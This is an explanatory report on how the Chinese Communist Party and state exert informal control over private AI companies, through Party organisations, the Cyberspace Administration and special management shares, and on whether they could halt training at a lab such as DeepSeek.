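# How the Chinese Communist Party and state control private AI companies informally, and whether they could halt a lab such as DeepSeek

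## The Party, the state and private AI companies in China

The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese state have several ways to steer a private AI company without passing a law or issuing a legal order. Party members form organisations inside companies, state investors hold small stakes with special rights, and officials give managers unpublished instructions. China's written AI rules mainly cover products available to the public and apply much less to the earlier stage of training a model. If Beijing wanted to interrupt training at a lab such as DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose open reasoning model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, it would probably use these informal methods, though how well they would work is uncertain.

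### Party and state

Two organisations govern China, the Communist Party and the state. The state has a legislature (the National People's Congress), a cabinet (the State Council), ministries, courts and local governments. The Party has its own hierarchy of committees, from the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee down to a committee in every province, city and county. Broadly, the Party sets policy and chooses who fills the senior posts, while the state writes the laws, grants licences and imposes fines. The same people often hold posts in both. Xi Jinping, for example, is general secretary of the Party and president of the state. The Party ranks above the state. Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, quotes Xi's 2017 formula that "the party leads all" across government, army, society and education.

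Party commissions connect the Party and the state by bringing together senior leaders and the heads of several agencies to set policy for one field. The two that matter most for AI are the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, and the Central Science and Technology Commission. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, heads the latter, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Once a commission has set policy, a ministry or regulator normally issues any decision that legally binds a company, such as a fine or the revocation of a licence.

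This division of labour breaks down at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the CAC to a State Council office created in 2011 to clean up online content. In 2014 it merged with the staff office of a Party group on cybersecurity that Xi chaired. When the Party upgraded that group to a commission in 2018, a State Council notice described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. The CAC writes rules and imposes fines under its state name, and serves as the office of Xi's commission under its Party name. A company that gets a call from the CAC therefore cannot easily tell whether it is dealing with a regulator or the Party leadership's own staff. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy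 head of the Party's propaganda department, as Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* notes. By August 2022 DigiChina had found no public report of any meeting of the commission.

### The bodies that govern AI

Several agencies regulate AI in China, each using its existing powers, and the CAC coordinates them, according to The Legal 500's 2026 overview, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The CAC drafted most of the AI-specific rules, and it runs the filing and security assessments that many public AI services must pass before launch. In April 2026 it started a nationwide campaign against applications that had skipped the filing, had weak security review or lacked the required labels on AI-generated content.

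The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's planning agency, influences AI through investment and infrastructure. In July 2026 its spokesperson Jiang Yi said that a national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment during the current five-year plan, and warned against everyone rushing to build at once, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Planning where data centres go gives the NDRC some influence over who can train large models, but that is very different from cutting off one customer's computing.

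The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, oversees telecommunications and helps to write technical standards. It also led the ten departments that issued the 2026 rules on ethics review. Other ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Public Security pursues crimes committed with AI, the Ministry of Science and Technology sets research policy, and the Ministry of Commerce controls exports.

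Below Beijing, every province and city has its own Party committee, whose secretary outranks the governor or mayor. Here too, one office can have both a Party and a state name. In a 2020 court case that DigiChina cites, the defendant was both Shanghai's internet information office and the office of the city Party committee's cyberspace commission. Local cyberspace offices supervise AI services, and a city's Party and government leaders also influence much of what a young company needs from officials, such as premises, subsidies and introductions to state investors. These leaders have reasons to be generous, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the AI regulations that Shanghai and Shenzhen adopted in 2022 as essentially strategy papers for promoting the industry. DeepSeek's local authorities are those of Hangzhou and Zhejiang province, whose interest in a famous local company may not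 always match Beijing's.

### Three types of company

The Party and state can use the ordinary chain of command to stop an AI project at a state-owned enterprise, such as the telecoms carrier China Mobile. The state owns these companies, and the Party picks their top managers.

The large private platforms are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. Each runs AI alongside many other businesses, such as shopping, payments, games, video or search. Those businesses all need official permission or tolerance, which gives regulators many ways to put pressure on the companies.

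DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad), MiniMax and StepFun are independent labs. They are much smaller than the platforms, and models are their main product. Several publish open weights, the numerical parameters of a model, which anyone can download and run. These labs have fewer side businesses for a regulator to threaten, but they also have less money and political influence to help them resist. Investment has begun to link labs and platforms. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) mentions a reported $15 billion that DeepSeek raised from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. In July 2026 officials discussed limits on overseas access to top Chinese models with two platforms, Alibaba and ByteDance, and one lab, Z.ai, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access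 to China’s top AI models* (2026).

"Private" here means that private shareholders own most of the company and that its founders or their managers run it. Johnson concludes that Chinese firms "are no longer private in any meaningful sense of the word" because the Party has fused them with itself. That conclusion rests largely on the Party's own documents and on company case studies whose details, as Johnson acknowledges, nobody can independently verify. Party documents are good evidence of what the Party wants from private companies, but weaker evidence that a given company will comply with a particular official request, and a halt would depend on that compliance.

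### What a formal legal process involves

A formal legal process here means one that ends in a written decision by a state body, under a named law, that the company can in principle contest. The written decision protects the company by recording what officials ordered and the facts and legal provision behind the order. The company can also ask for a hearing before a heavier penalty becomes final. Afterwards it can apply for administrative reconsideration, in which another government body, usually a higher one, reviews the decision. It can also sue the agency in court. The Administrative Punishment Law sets the procedure for fines, licence revocations and business closures, and a 2021 revision strengthened it by requiring agencies to publish penalty decisions that have social impact.

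These protections are unreliable against the CAC. DigiChina found that the agency's own enforcement provisions allow hearings, reconsideration and lawsuits, but that it had not updated them after the 2021 revision and that they may cover only online content. DigiChina found no lawsuit against the central CAC. In 2019 a Harbin court held that the city's counterpart of the CAC could not be sued because it was not an administrative organ. Shanghai's counterpart appeared in court the next year, apparently without raising that defence. When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

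A formal decision from the CAC may give a company little practical recourse, but it commits officials to a date, a legal basis and a named penalty. Other companies, investors and foreign governments can also see at least that the decision was made. Officials can give an oral instruction without committing to any of these details or letting outsiders know about it.

### Written powers over AI in late 2026

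China still has no national AI statute. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised on 3 November to speed up work on a comprehensive law. The legislature had put AI on its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500 found no official draft. Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and said that developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Such rules could cover training, but they are still only plans. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI but no detailed duties for companies. The AI Safety Governance Framework, updated to a third version in September 2026, is not binding.

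The central binding text remains the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. An English translation appears in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Services able to sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms (Article 17). Providers must explain their models, training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask (Article 19). Where other laws provide no penalty, regulators can warn a provider or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious (Article 21). The April 2023 draft also allowed fines and permanent termination of a service, but the final text dropped both, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023).

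Article 2, which sets the scope of the Measures, is the most important clause for a halt. The Measures apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. They do not apply where companies, universities and other bodies research, develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services" to that public. The drafters added this exclusion after public comment. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) judged in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that it greatly reduced the compliance burden at the development stage.

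DeepSeek complicates the reading because it runs a public chatbot. A strict reader could argue that a company that already serves the public has lost the exclusion for all its work. The Han Kun lawyers instead apply the exclusion to the technology, so a model nobody outside the company can use stays outside the Measures. The interpretation in The Legal 500 is much the same, and it fits the opening words of Article 2 better. Even the strict reading would give officials only limited power over training. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful data in pre-training, and an inspector could ask DeepSeek about that data, but the Measures do not require a permit to start a training run or provide for an order to end one. The sanction that the Measures themselves create applies to the service.

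Three other sets of rules partly fill the gap. The ethics review measures, which China released in final trial form in April 2026, come closest to covering training. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* explains that they developed from a draft that required organisations creating AI models to set up or hire ethics committees. Models with a strong influence on public opinion, which could plausibly include a large chatbot model, may also need review by outside experts. A hostile review could delay a project, but the measures are poorly suited to stopping one suddenly because a committee that the company appoints does most of the reviewing.

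General laws on cybersecurity and data also apply, and their penalties are heavier. Officials can revoke a company's business licence for a serious breach of the Data Security Law. That would end all of the company's operations, including training, but officials would first need to find a violation.

Export control has moved fastest. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also required companies that transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there to register immediately, without waiting for the final list. The proposed controls do not cover use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to a state-media account summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China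 won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The commerce ministry presents the regime as light, and in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) its spokesperson promised open-source releases automatic licences, more or less on filing. Yet the same state-media account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights by registering, which suggests that registering may amount to getting permission. Either way, companies now face a written state procedure between finishing a model and releasing it worldwide. Two months before the notice, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

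None of these rules directly authorizes officials to order a private company to stop training an unreleased model. To do so, they would have to stretch a law written for another purpose, wait for a new law, or use informal influence.

### Four kinds of halt

Halting a lab can mean four different things, and the written powers differ sharply between them. Here, a training run means the continuous computation, lasting days to months, that produces a model.

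| Kind of halt | Example | Written power in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a public service | The CAC orders DeepSeek to take its chatbot offline. | Clear: suspension under the Interim Measures |
| Blocking a model's release | Officials tell DeepSeek not to publish the weights of a finished model. | Partial: filing for public services at home, export rules for transfers abroad |
| Stopping a training run | DeepSeek's engineers shut down a half-finished computation because officials told them to. | None aimed at it; ethics review or a data-law penalty might reach it indirectly |
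| Ending a research programme | DeepSeek disbands the team that builds its largest models and starts no more runs. | None aimed at it, short of closing the business for a violation |

A company can comply with one of these orders and continue its other work. DeepSeek could take its chatbot offline for a month while still training its next model, or finish a model and keep the weights on its own servers. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a company that kept its chips, its staff and the latest copy could also resume a stopped run within days of officials losing interest. To end a research programme, officials would have to keep the company from restarting it, at its own site or on rented machines elsewhere, which would require continuing supervision as well as an order.

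## Party organisations inside private companies

Officials who wanted to keep a research programme closed would need someone inside the company to tell them if it restarted. The Party already has such people at many private companies. A Party organisation, or Party cell, is a branch, general branch or committee for the Party members who work at a company. At a state-owned enterprise, it considers major decisions before the board does. At a private company, it usually has no formal say in business decisions, but it gives local officials a contact, a source of information and some influence over employees who belong to the Party.

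### What the law and the Party's rules require

The basic legal text is the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024. Article 18 provides for Party organisations in companies, in accordance with the Party constitution, and requires companies to supply the "necessary conditions" for those organisations' activities. It does not distinguish between private, state-owned and foreign-invested companies, and it sets no penalty. It also does not specify what a Party organisation may do, as the US-China Business Council noted in its *Fact Sheet* on Party groups in foreign companies when the clause was still Article 19. Some commentaries still use the old number, which appears in China Daily's *Companies Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). The substance of the clause has not changed since then.

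Article 18 leaves the details to the Party's own rules. Under Article 30 of the constitution of the Communist Party of China (2022), any company with at least three full Party members should form a Party organisation. Under Article 33, the Party committee in a state-owned enterprise plays a leadership role and discusses and decides major company matters. In a non-state company, the Party organisation instead carries out Party policy, guides and supervises the company in obeying the law, leads the trade union and the Communist Youth League, and promotes the company's healthy development. Article 33 does not give it the power to decide or veto business matters. An earlier constitution of the Communist Party of China (2010) used nearly the same words about guiding and overseeing private companies, so the constitution has given these organisations little new authority under Xi.

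The National People's Congress made the same distinction in the Company Law. Article 170 gives the Party organisation a "leading role" only in state-invested companies, which Article 168 limits to companies that the state wholly owns or controls. A private lab does not become a state-invested company by selling a small stake to a state fund.

Article 17 does require private companies to ask for their trade union's opinion before deciding on restructuring, dissolution or other major operating issues. *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Ma, 2024) describes Party rules from 2000 under which the Party organisation leads the union and, in a small company, one person may run both. The Party organisation could therefore give its opinion through the union before a lab shut a division, though management would not have to follow it.

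Since 2018 regulators and Party leaders have asked more of private companies, mostly in vague terms. *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies* (Chen and Lin, 2021) reports that Article 5 of the securities regulator's 2018 corporate governance code requires every listed company to have a Party organisation, give it resources and write Party provisions into its charter. The charter requirement makes more sense as a rule for state-controlled companies. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, Lin and Milhaupt (2021) found no public statement up to the end of 2018 suggesting that private companies should amend their charters this way.

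The demand that private companies have a Party organisation at all is much older. The Party's central personnel department required one in 2000 at any private company with at least three Party members, as Ma recounts, and the Central Committee's General Office repeated the goal of full coverage in 2012. In December 2019, as Lin and Milhaupt note, the Central Committee and the State Council again asked private companies to establish Party committees and carry out "Party building", the Party's term for recruiting members and strengthening its organisations. The Central Committee's *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy* followed in September 2020. United front work is the Party's effort to win over influential people outside its ranks, including business owners. In the document, the Central Committee asked united front officials to "guide" private companies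 in improving their corporate governance. A passage translated in CSIS's *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector* describes this work as an important means by which the Party leads the private economy.

In April 2025, the legislature wrote the principle of Party leadership into the Private Economy Promotion Law. Article 2 requires work on promoting the private economy to uphold Party leadership and ensure the "correct political direction" of private business. The article covers promotion work, which is mainly a task for government, and does not require a company to follow instructions from its own Party branch. Taken together, the provisions described here oblige a private company to accommodate a Party organisation, but not to obey it.

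### How a Party organisation works

Party members at a company form the organisation with the approval of a higher Party body, often at the urging of local officials. For internet companies, Ma identifies two local bodies that do this. The Internet Sector Party Committee, led by the local cyberspace office, promotes Party building at internet companies. The Two New Organizations Committee oversees Party building across private companies and social organisations, and its head is also a deputy head of the local Party's personnel department. If a company has no Party organisation, officials can send an adviser to help create one, or encourage the company to start with a union or a Youth League branch.

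In practice, officials apply the three-member rule loosely. Some companies above the threshold have no Party organisation because they have no suitable secretary, or because employees have left their Party membership registered elsewhere. Ma found that officials have seldom penalised these companies. Companies below the threshold can also have a Party organisation if officials consider them important. In Dezhou, a city in Shandong province, six Party members from five internet companies formed a joint branch in 2020.

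The form of a Party organisation normally depends on how many Party members the company has. Three to 50 members make a branch, 50 to 100 a general branch, and more than 100 a committee. Ma attributes these thresholds to Article 30 of the Party constitution, but the current article sets only the minimum of three. It otherwise refers to the number of members, the needs of the work and approval by a higher Party body. The higher body can therefore authorise a committee at an important company with fewer than 100 Party members.

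Members elect their leaders for terms of three to five years, and the Party body above them must approve the choice of secretary. Under the rules from 2000, that body can also appoint someone itself if the "conditions" for an election are not ready, but the rules did not define those conditions. Most secretaries at large internet companies are already managers there. Ma cites official figures from 2021 on 722 internet companies that the cyberspace authorities considered important. All had Party organisations, and at 76.7% the secretary was a senior manager.

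A manager who is also the Party secretary can get the Party's message heard at the top of the company, but has a salary, colleagues and perhaps shares that depend on the business. Under Article 180 of the Company Law, managers must also act in the company's best interests. If the Party told the company to abandon an expensive training run, that duty could conflict with the secretary's duty to carry out Party decisions. Ma summarises accounts from before Xi took power, which suggest that business usually came first. In these accounts, managers who led Party organisations repeated the leaders' speeches and concentrated on making money, while companies easily bypassed secretaries who were not senior managers. Ma argues that Party organisations have gained influence since 2012.

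The secretary reports to local Party bodies. Central Party institutions do not deal directly with the Internet Sector Party Committees and must work through their own local branches. An instruction from Beijing sent through this channel to a lab in Hangzhou would pass through local officials, who may want to protect a famous local company. However, the head of an Internet Sector Party Committee also directs the local cyberspace office and is a deputy director of the local propaganda department, so the official who supervises a lab's Party work also helps to regulate its chatbot. A lab has reason to comply with a polite request from that official, even though the Party organisation has no legal power over the company, because the same person can make trouble for its product.

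Much of the routine activity has little to do with business. Members study the leaders' speeches together and visit sites from the war against Japan. They also recruit colleagues. Yuewen, an online reading platform, created its Party organisation in 2015, and one of the organisation's priorities was to recruit the company's co-founder and chief editor. Some companies hold joint events with other companies' Party organisations, which in practice can be professional networking. In Beijing, the financial technology company Umfintech held such events with a department of the state-owned carrier China Mobile.

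Other activities are more closely tied to running the company. Central guidance from 2012 suggested inviting the Party secretary to important company meetings. The secretary can pass the company's complaints about hiring, unclear policies or unfair competition to officials who may be able to help, and can also tell them what is happening inside the company. According to Ma, Party organisations let officials follow content moderation, the hiring of editorial staff and investment plans. These organisations also recommend Party members for management and technical posts, and company leaders for seats in legislatures and political advisory bodies.

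A Party organisation has direct authority over individuals only in matters of discipline. The Party constitution provides five penalties: a warning, a serious warning, removal from Party posts, probation within the Party for up to two years, and expulsion. The branch decides the penalty at a meeting, and a Party committee approves it. Important or complicated cases go to a discipline commission at county level or above, which can also act on its own in special circumstances. The member can appeal.

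These penalties apply only to Party members and affect their standing in the Party. An engineer who ignored a Party instruction to stop a computation could lose Party membership and, with it, prospects in government or at a state-owned enterprise, but the company would still decide whether to keep the engineer. A colleague outside the Party could restart the computation without risking Party discipline. Officials can put harsher pressure on individuals, including detention and travel limits, whether or not the company has a Party organisation.

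### What companies have written into their charters

A company can give its Party organisation more power by amending its charter, the document that sets out how the company governs itself. In 2015 the Party began to require this of state-owned enterprises. The aim, according to the Party's trial regulations for these enterprises, is to integrate Party leadership "into all aspects of corporate governance". A model text from 2017 contained ten provisions. Some are symbolic, such as a promise to follow the Party constitution. Others require the board or the managers to consult the Party committee before major decisions, or give the committee a role in choosing managers. Air China's charter, one of several that Chen and Lin quote, requires directors to consult the Party committee before they decide major issues and allows the committee to comment on candidates for management or propose its own.

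To find out how far this model had spread, Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen from 2015 to 2018. They used a program to pick out likely amendments, then read each charter and recorded which of the ten provisions it contained.

The policy required state-owned companies to adopt provisions, but 105 of the 1,008 in the study, about 10%, had adopted none by the end of 2018. That share was higher among companies under the central government (12.8%) than among those under local governments (9.2%). Of the 2,438 private companies, 143, or nearly 6%, adopted provisions without being required to, mostly symbolic ones.

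| Charter provision | State-owned companies that amended | Private companies that amended |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Party constitution | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Establish a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Fund Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the Party committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the Party committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
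| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

The percentages cover only companies that amended their charters. About 53 private companies, roughly 2% of all the private companies in the study, promised that their boards would consult the Party committee, but the boards kept the final decision.

Political connections help explain which private companies volunteered to adopt the provisions. Lin and Milhaupt counted a company as connected if its chief executive or at least one director had held a government or Party post of a certain rank. Connected companies were 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to adopt, a large difference when the average was below 6%. Connections were only weakly related to how much power a company gave the Party. Direct state shareholding was more strongly related, and private companies in which the state held more shares adopted more provisions, particularly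 on personnel. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that most private companies were showing loyalty without giving the Party a real place in their governance. The data fit that conclusion well but cannot rule out that local officials quietly pressured some companies.

Shareholders also limited the policy, because a charter amendment needs two-thirds of the votes. In January 2017 shareholders of Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-owned company, rejected one. The agency that manages state companies then temporarily suspended amendments wherever the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. The company's shareholders approved the proposal almost unanimously four months later. The response to the lost vote suggests that the Party does not simply dictate to companies. The later approval suggests that it can usually get its way by persisting at a company the state controls.

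Chen and Lin found more resistance among companies listed in Hong Kong, where 140 of 423 mainland businesses had adopted any Party provision by the end of 2018. The place of incorporation made the greatest difference. Of the 260 companies incorporated in mainland China, 139 had adopted a provision, compared with one of the 163 incorporated elsewhere, even though most of the 163 were state-owned. Of the 124 private companies, 19 had adopted a provision, and 16 of those 19 agreed to consult the Party organisation before major decisions. That share is much higher than Lin and Milhaupt found on the mainland exchanges, but it comes from very few companies.

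The Hong Kong study also measured how investors reacted. For each company, Chen and Lin predicted share returns from the movement of the Hang Seng index, then added up the daily differences between actual and predicted returns. Over the 11 days around Xi's speech of 12 October 2016 on Party leadership in state-owned enterprises, returns were on average 2.07% higher than predicted. Around 3 January 2017, which they give as the date the model provisions were published, returns were 1.52% lower than predicted. Chen and Lin suggest that investors did not understand what the policy meant until they saw the details.

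That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The October speech came just after a long national holiday, and Chen and Lin acknowledge that the holiday may have lifted share prices. Their footnote dates the official notice with the model provisions to March 2017, so it is unclear how much investors knew in January. About seven in ten of the companies were state-owned. The result suggests that some investors expected Party involvement to cost them money, but it does not measure what a Party organisation does at a private lab.

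Charters are also an incomplete guide to influence. A company can have an active Party organisation that its charter never mentions, and officials can pressure managers regardless of what is in the charter. The charter studies do establish that very few listed private companies had given the Party a formal right to be heard before major decisions. The studies end in 2018, before the Central Committee and the State Council renewed their call on private companies in December 2019, so the share may have risen since.

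### How many private companies have one

Party organisations have become much more common in private companies. At the end of 1999, only 1.5% of China's 1.58 million private companies had one, according to Party figures that Ma cites. By the end of 2016 the share was 67.8% of 2.73 million, a figure that Chen and Lin take from the legal scholar Xianchu Zhang. The two totals are hard to compare. The later one is less than double the earlier one despite 17 years of rapid growth, so it probably leaves out many small companies. If so, the real share of all private companies was lower than 67.8%.

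A high coverage rate is also weak evidence that the party organisations are strong. Local officials have an incentive to report progress, and a branch of three people who rarely meet counts the same as an active committee with thousands of members. Joint branches like the one in Dezhou can raise coverage without putting a functioning organisation inside each company.

The best evidence for the technology sector comes from Ma, who looked for Party organisations at the 100 companies in a 2020 ranking of China's leading internet businesses. Only 18 companies mentioned Party building on their own websites, so the rest of the data came from other sites, mainly news reports. Ma found a Party organisation at 76 of the 89 private companies, or 85%; the other 11 companies in the ranking were state-owned. Every company in the top 30 had one. Ma found no public information about the remaining 13 private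 companies, which may just not have advertised their Party work.

The timing suggests official pressure. Of the 76 private companies, 57 formed their first Party organisation in 2013 or later, after Xi took power, and many had operated for years without one. Among small companies near the bottom of the ranking, those that published content or ran platforms for the public usually had a Party organisation. Those without a known one mostly sold services to other businesses, such as data centres or recruitment. The gaming company Kunlun Tech was an exception, and Ma notes that it earned about 70% of its revenue abroad and so depended less on the Party's goodwill.

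In return, companies with Party organisations found it easier to get bank loans and meet officials, and their leaders had a better chance of a seat in a legislature or an advisory body. Zhou Hongyi, the president of the cybersecurity company 360 Group, joined the national advisory body in 2018, seven years after the company formed its first Party organisation. He later used the seat to propose digital security services for cities, a market in which 360 would have an advantage. Ma describes the relationship as a negotiation on unequal terms. Companies' interest in Party building depends on whether it brings benefits or inconvenience, but they can hardly refuse once local Party officials approach them directly, because a refusal would look like defiance.

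### Command, loyalty and information

Observers disagree about what purpose this activity serves. If Johnson is right that the Party has fused private companies with itself, a Party organisation should work as a channel of command, with the secretary passing on officials' decisions and the company carrying them out. The other view is that companies host Party organisations mainly to show loyalty, while officials use them mainly to learn what is going on. A commentary in Sixth Tone's *Inside the Communist Party’s Private Sector Push* (2021) gives the stated purpose as bringing companies and the state closer together, which is milder than command.

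Weibo, China's largest microblogging platform, offers the best support for the command view, because Party building there changed who did sensitive work. Under pressure from Party bodies in Beijing, the company created a Party committee in 2015. It also placed Party members in content moderation jobs, where officials expected them to remove harmful posts more eagerly than other employees would. But regulators already enforced a legal duty to moderate content, so the Party members were helping Weibo do something it had to do anyway. Requiring a company to stop a lawful research project would be a much larger demand.

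Ma also sees Party organisations gaining power over appointments, and cites the gaming company 37 Interactive Entertainment, where 46% of senior managers were Party members. This is weak evidence, because able and ambitious people in China often join the Party. A company could therefore have many members in senior posts even if its Party organisation chose none of them. Ma, who otherwise stresses the Party's advantage over companies, states that Party organisations have no decision-making power in private ones.

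Alibaba's experience in 2020 and 2021 counts against the view that Party organisations command companies. Its founder, Jack Ma, publicly attacked financial regulators even though he was a Party member and the company had had a Party organisation for two decades. Alibaba's good relations with the Party did not protect it when Beijing responded through state regulators. The securities regulator interrupted the share listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, and state regulators later fined Alibaba about 18.2 billion yuan for monopolistic practices.

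No commands are known, but some may have been given, because a quiet instruction from a local official to a Party secretary would leave little trace. The evidence still fits the second view better. A Party organisation helps officials learn about a company, reach its managers and identify employees who may be willing to cooperate. To make an unwilling company give up something valuable, officials need an outside threat, such as a regulator's power to suspend its service.

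Information may be the most useful of these contributions to a halt. Officials need no inside help to confirm that a chatbot has been closed, since anyone can check whether it is online, but a training run is much harder to observe from outside. A Party member on the engineering team could notice that a supposedly cancelled run had resumed and tell the secretary or an official. This would work only if the member knew about the run, understood what it was and chose to report colleagues. A lab could also limit what most of its staff know about its largest projects.

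### Party organisations at AI companies

The large platforms that now build AI models had Party organisations before the current AI race began. Ma reports that Alibaba established a branch in 2000 and had about 3,300 Party members by 2018. Baidu formed a branch in 2005 and upgraded it to a committee in 2011. All of the top 30 companies in the 2020 ranking had Party organisations, and Tencent and ByteDance were almost certainly among them, given their size. It is unclear whether these organisations have any particular role in the platforms' AI divisions.

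Ma's data give no direct evidence about Party organisations at the independent labs. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun did not yet exist when the 2020 ranking came out. The ranking also covered only internet businesses, so it left out High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew. The pattern among older internet companies does allow a guess about the labs.

That pattern suggests that DeepSeek probably has a Party organisation or will come under pressure to form one. A company's youth makes little difference, since 19 of the 23 private companies in the ranking that started after 2012 had one, almost the same share as among older companies. DeepSeek also runs a public chatbot, and its fame makes it hard for Hangzhou's Party officials to overlook. A lab that recruits largely from Chinese universities is likely to employ at least three Party members. However, companies can go for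 years without forming a Party organisation, and before its sudden fame DeepSeek was the kind of small research company that attracts little attention from local Party bodies.

If DeepSeek has a Party organisation, it is probably a branch or general branch, because the company is far smaller than Alibaba or Baidu. Its secretary would most likely be one of DeepSeek's managers. Hangzhou officials could ask that person to argue for stopping a training run, and could later ask whether it had stopped. Unless DeepSeek's charter says otherwise, the Party post would not give the secretary authority to order the engineers to shut the run down. That order would have to come from the people who run the company.

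## Special management shares and the rights they carry

A state shareholder can be more directly involved in a company's decisions than a Party secretary can, because it can negotiate for a board seat. Since 2020, state investors have bought 1% stakes in Chinese subsidiaries of Weibo, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. These special management shares, or golden shares, can carry the right to appoint a director and veto certain decisions. The rights vary between companies, and those on public record mostly concern content. Such rights are much more useful for blocking a company's plans than for stopping something it is already doing.

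### From media reform to news licences

Special management shares began as a way for the state to own less of a company. Xi encouraged them in a 2013 reform proposal, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief from the corporate-data company Sayari. A government fund would hold a small stake in a large media company or its subsidiary. The company could then raise money from Chinese and foreign investors and compete abroad without the government losing all influence over it. Sayari relies on a later newspaper account of the proposal, but Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* describes the same purpose for state-owned enterprises in general, where the state could give up its majority holdings and stay in control.

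That loosened state control over a state-owned publisher. Private internet companies had no state shareholder to begin with, so applying the same device to them increased the state's role. In 2016 the authorities planned to make popular video platforms sell between 1% and 10% of their shares to a state-owned enterprise with power to oversee their production and decisions, according to Global Voices' *China Mandates State-Private Management Model to Censor the Internet* (2016), which cites the business magazine Caixin. That year the media regulator also advised state groups taking such shares to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a January 2023 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The advice gave state buyers a negotiating position but did not by itself give them any rights in a company.

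The CAC wrote the special management share into binding rules in May 2017. The rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), require a licence for anyone who provides news to the public through a website, app, microblog or live stream. Article 6 sets the conditions for the licence and adds that news providers "meeting conditions shall be subject to a special management share system", leaving the details to separate CAC rules. The article does not specify which providers qualify, how large the stake should be or what powers come with it. Sayari overstates this provision by describing it as an order to all internet news providers.

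The CAC therefore both grants the licence and runs the share system. When a private company applies for a licence, the provincial cyberspace office makes a first check and the CAC decides. The licence lasts three years, and the company must report any change of shareholders that affects its licence conditions. The fine for operating without a licence is only 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, but officials can also order the service to stop. A company that refuses to sell a share to a CAC-backed fund still needs the CAC's permission to operate, and will need it again within three years.

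Ordinary company law gives the owner of 1% very little power. According to a Digitimes article on DeepSeek's ownership, the most important shareholder decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so blocking one takes more than one-third. A state investor with 1% can get a veto only through the company's charter or a contract, and the other owners have to agree to it. They could in principle vote to remove the veto later, unless the charter or contract prevents that, but they would then have to deal with the CAC over their next licence.

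### From the fund to the boardroom

The main buyer of these shares is the China Internet Investment Fund. According to Caixin Global's *Beijing Launches 100 Billion Yuan Internet Fund* (2017), the finance ministry announced the fund in January 2017 with a target of 100 billion yuan, and investors had already committed 30 billion. Its main backers were the CAC, the finance ministry and the Party's propaganda department. The first investors included China Mobile and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China.

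The fund also invests more broadly. Its website listed 40 projects at the time of the ByteDance purchase and named AI among its priorities, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake*. A company can therefore have the fund as a shareholder without granting it special rights.

The fund holds its four best-known stakes through small companies whose names begin with Wangtou, roughly "internet investment". Wangtou Tongda holds the stake in Weibo's subsidiary, Wangtou Zhongwen in ByteDance's subsidiary, Wangtou Suicheng in Alibaba's subsidiary and Wangtou Zhicheng in Tencent's subsidiary. Sayari found that some of the same people run several of these companies. Yang Zhao appears to have become a director of Wangtou Tongda in June 2023 and is also the legal representative of Wangtou Zhicheng. Wangtou Zhongwen has a slightly different structure because three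 state entities own it, including a fund backed by the CAC, according to government shareholder data reported by Euronews (2021).

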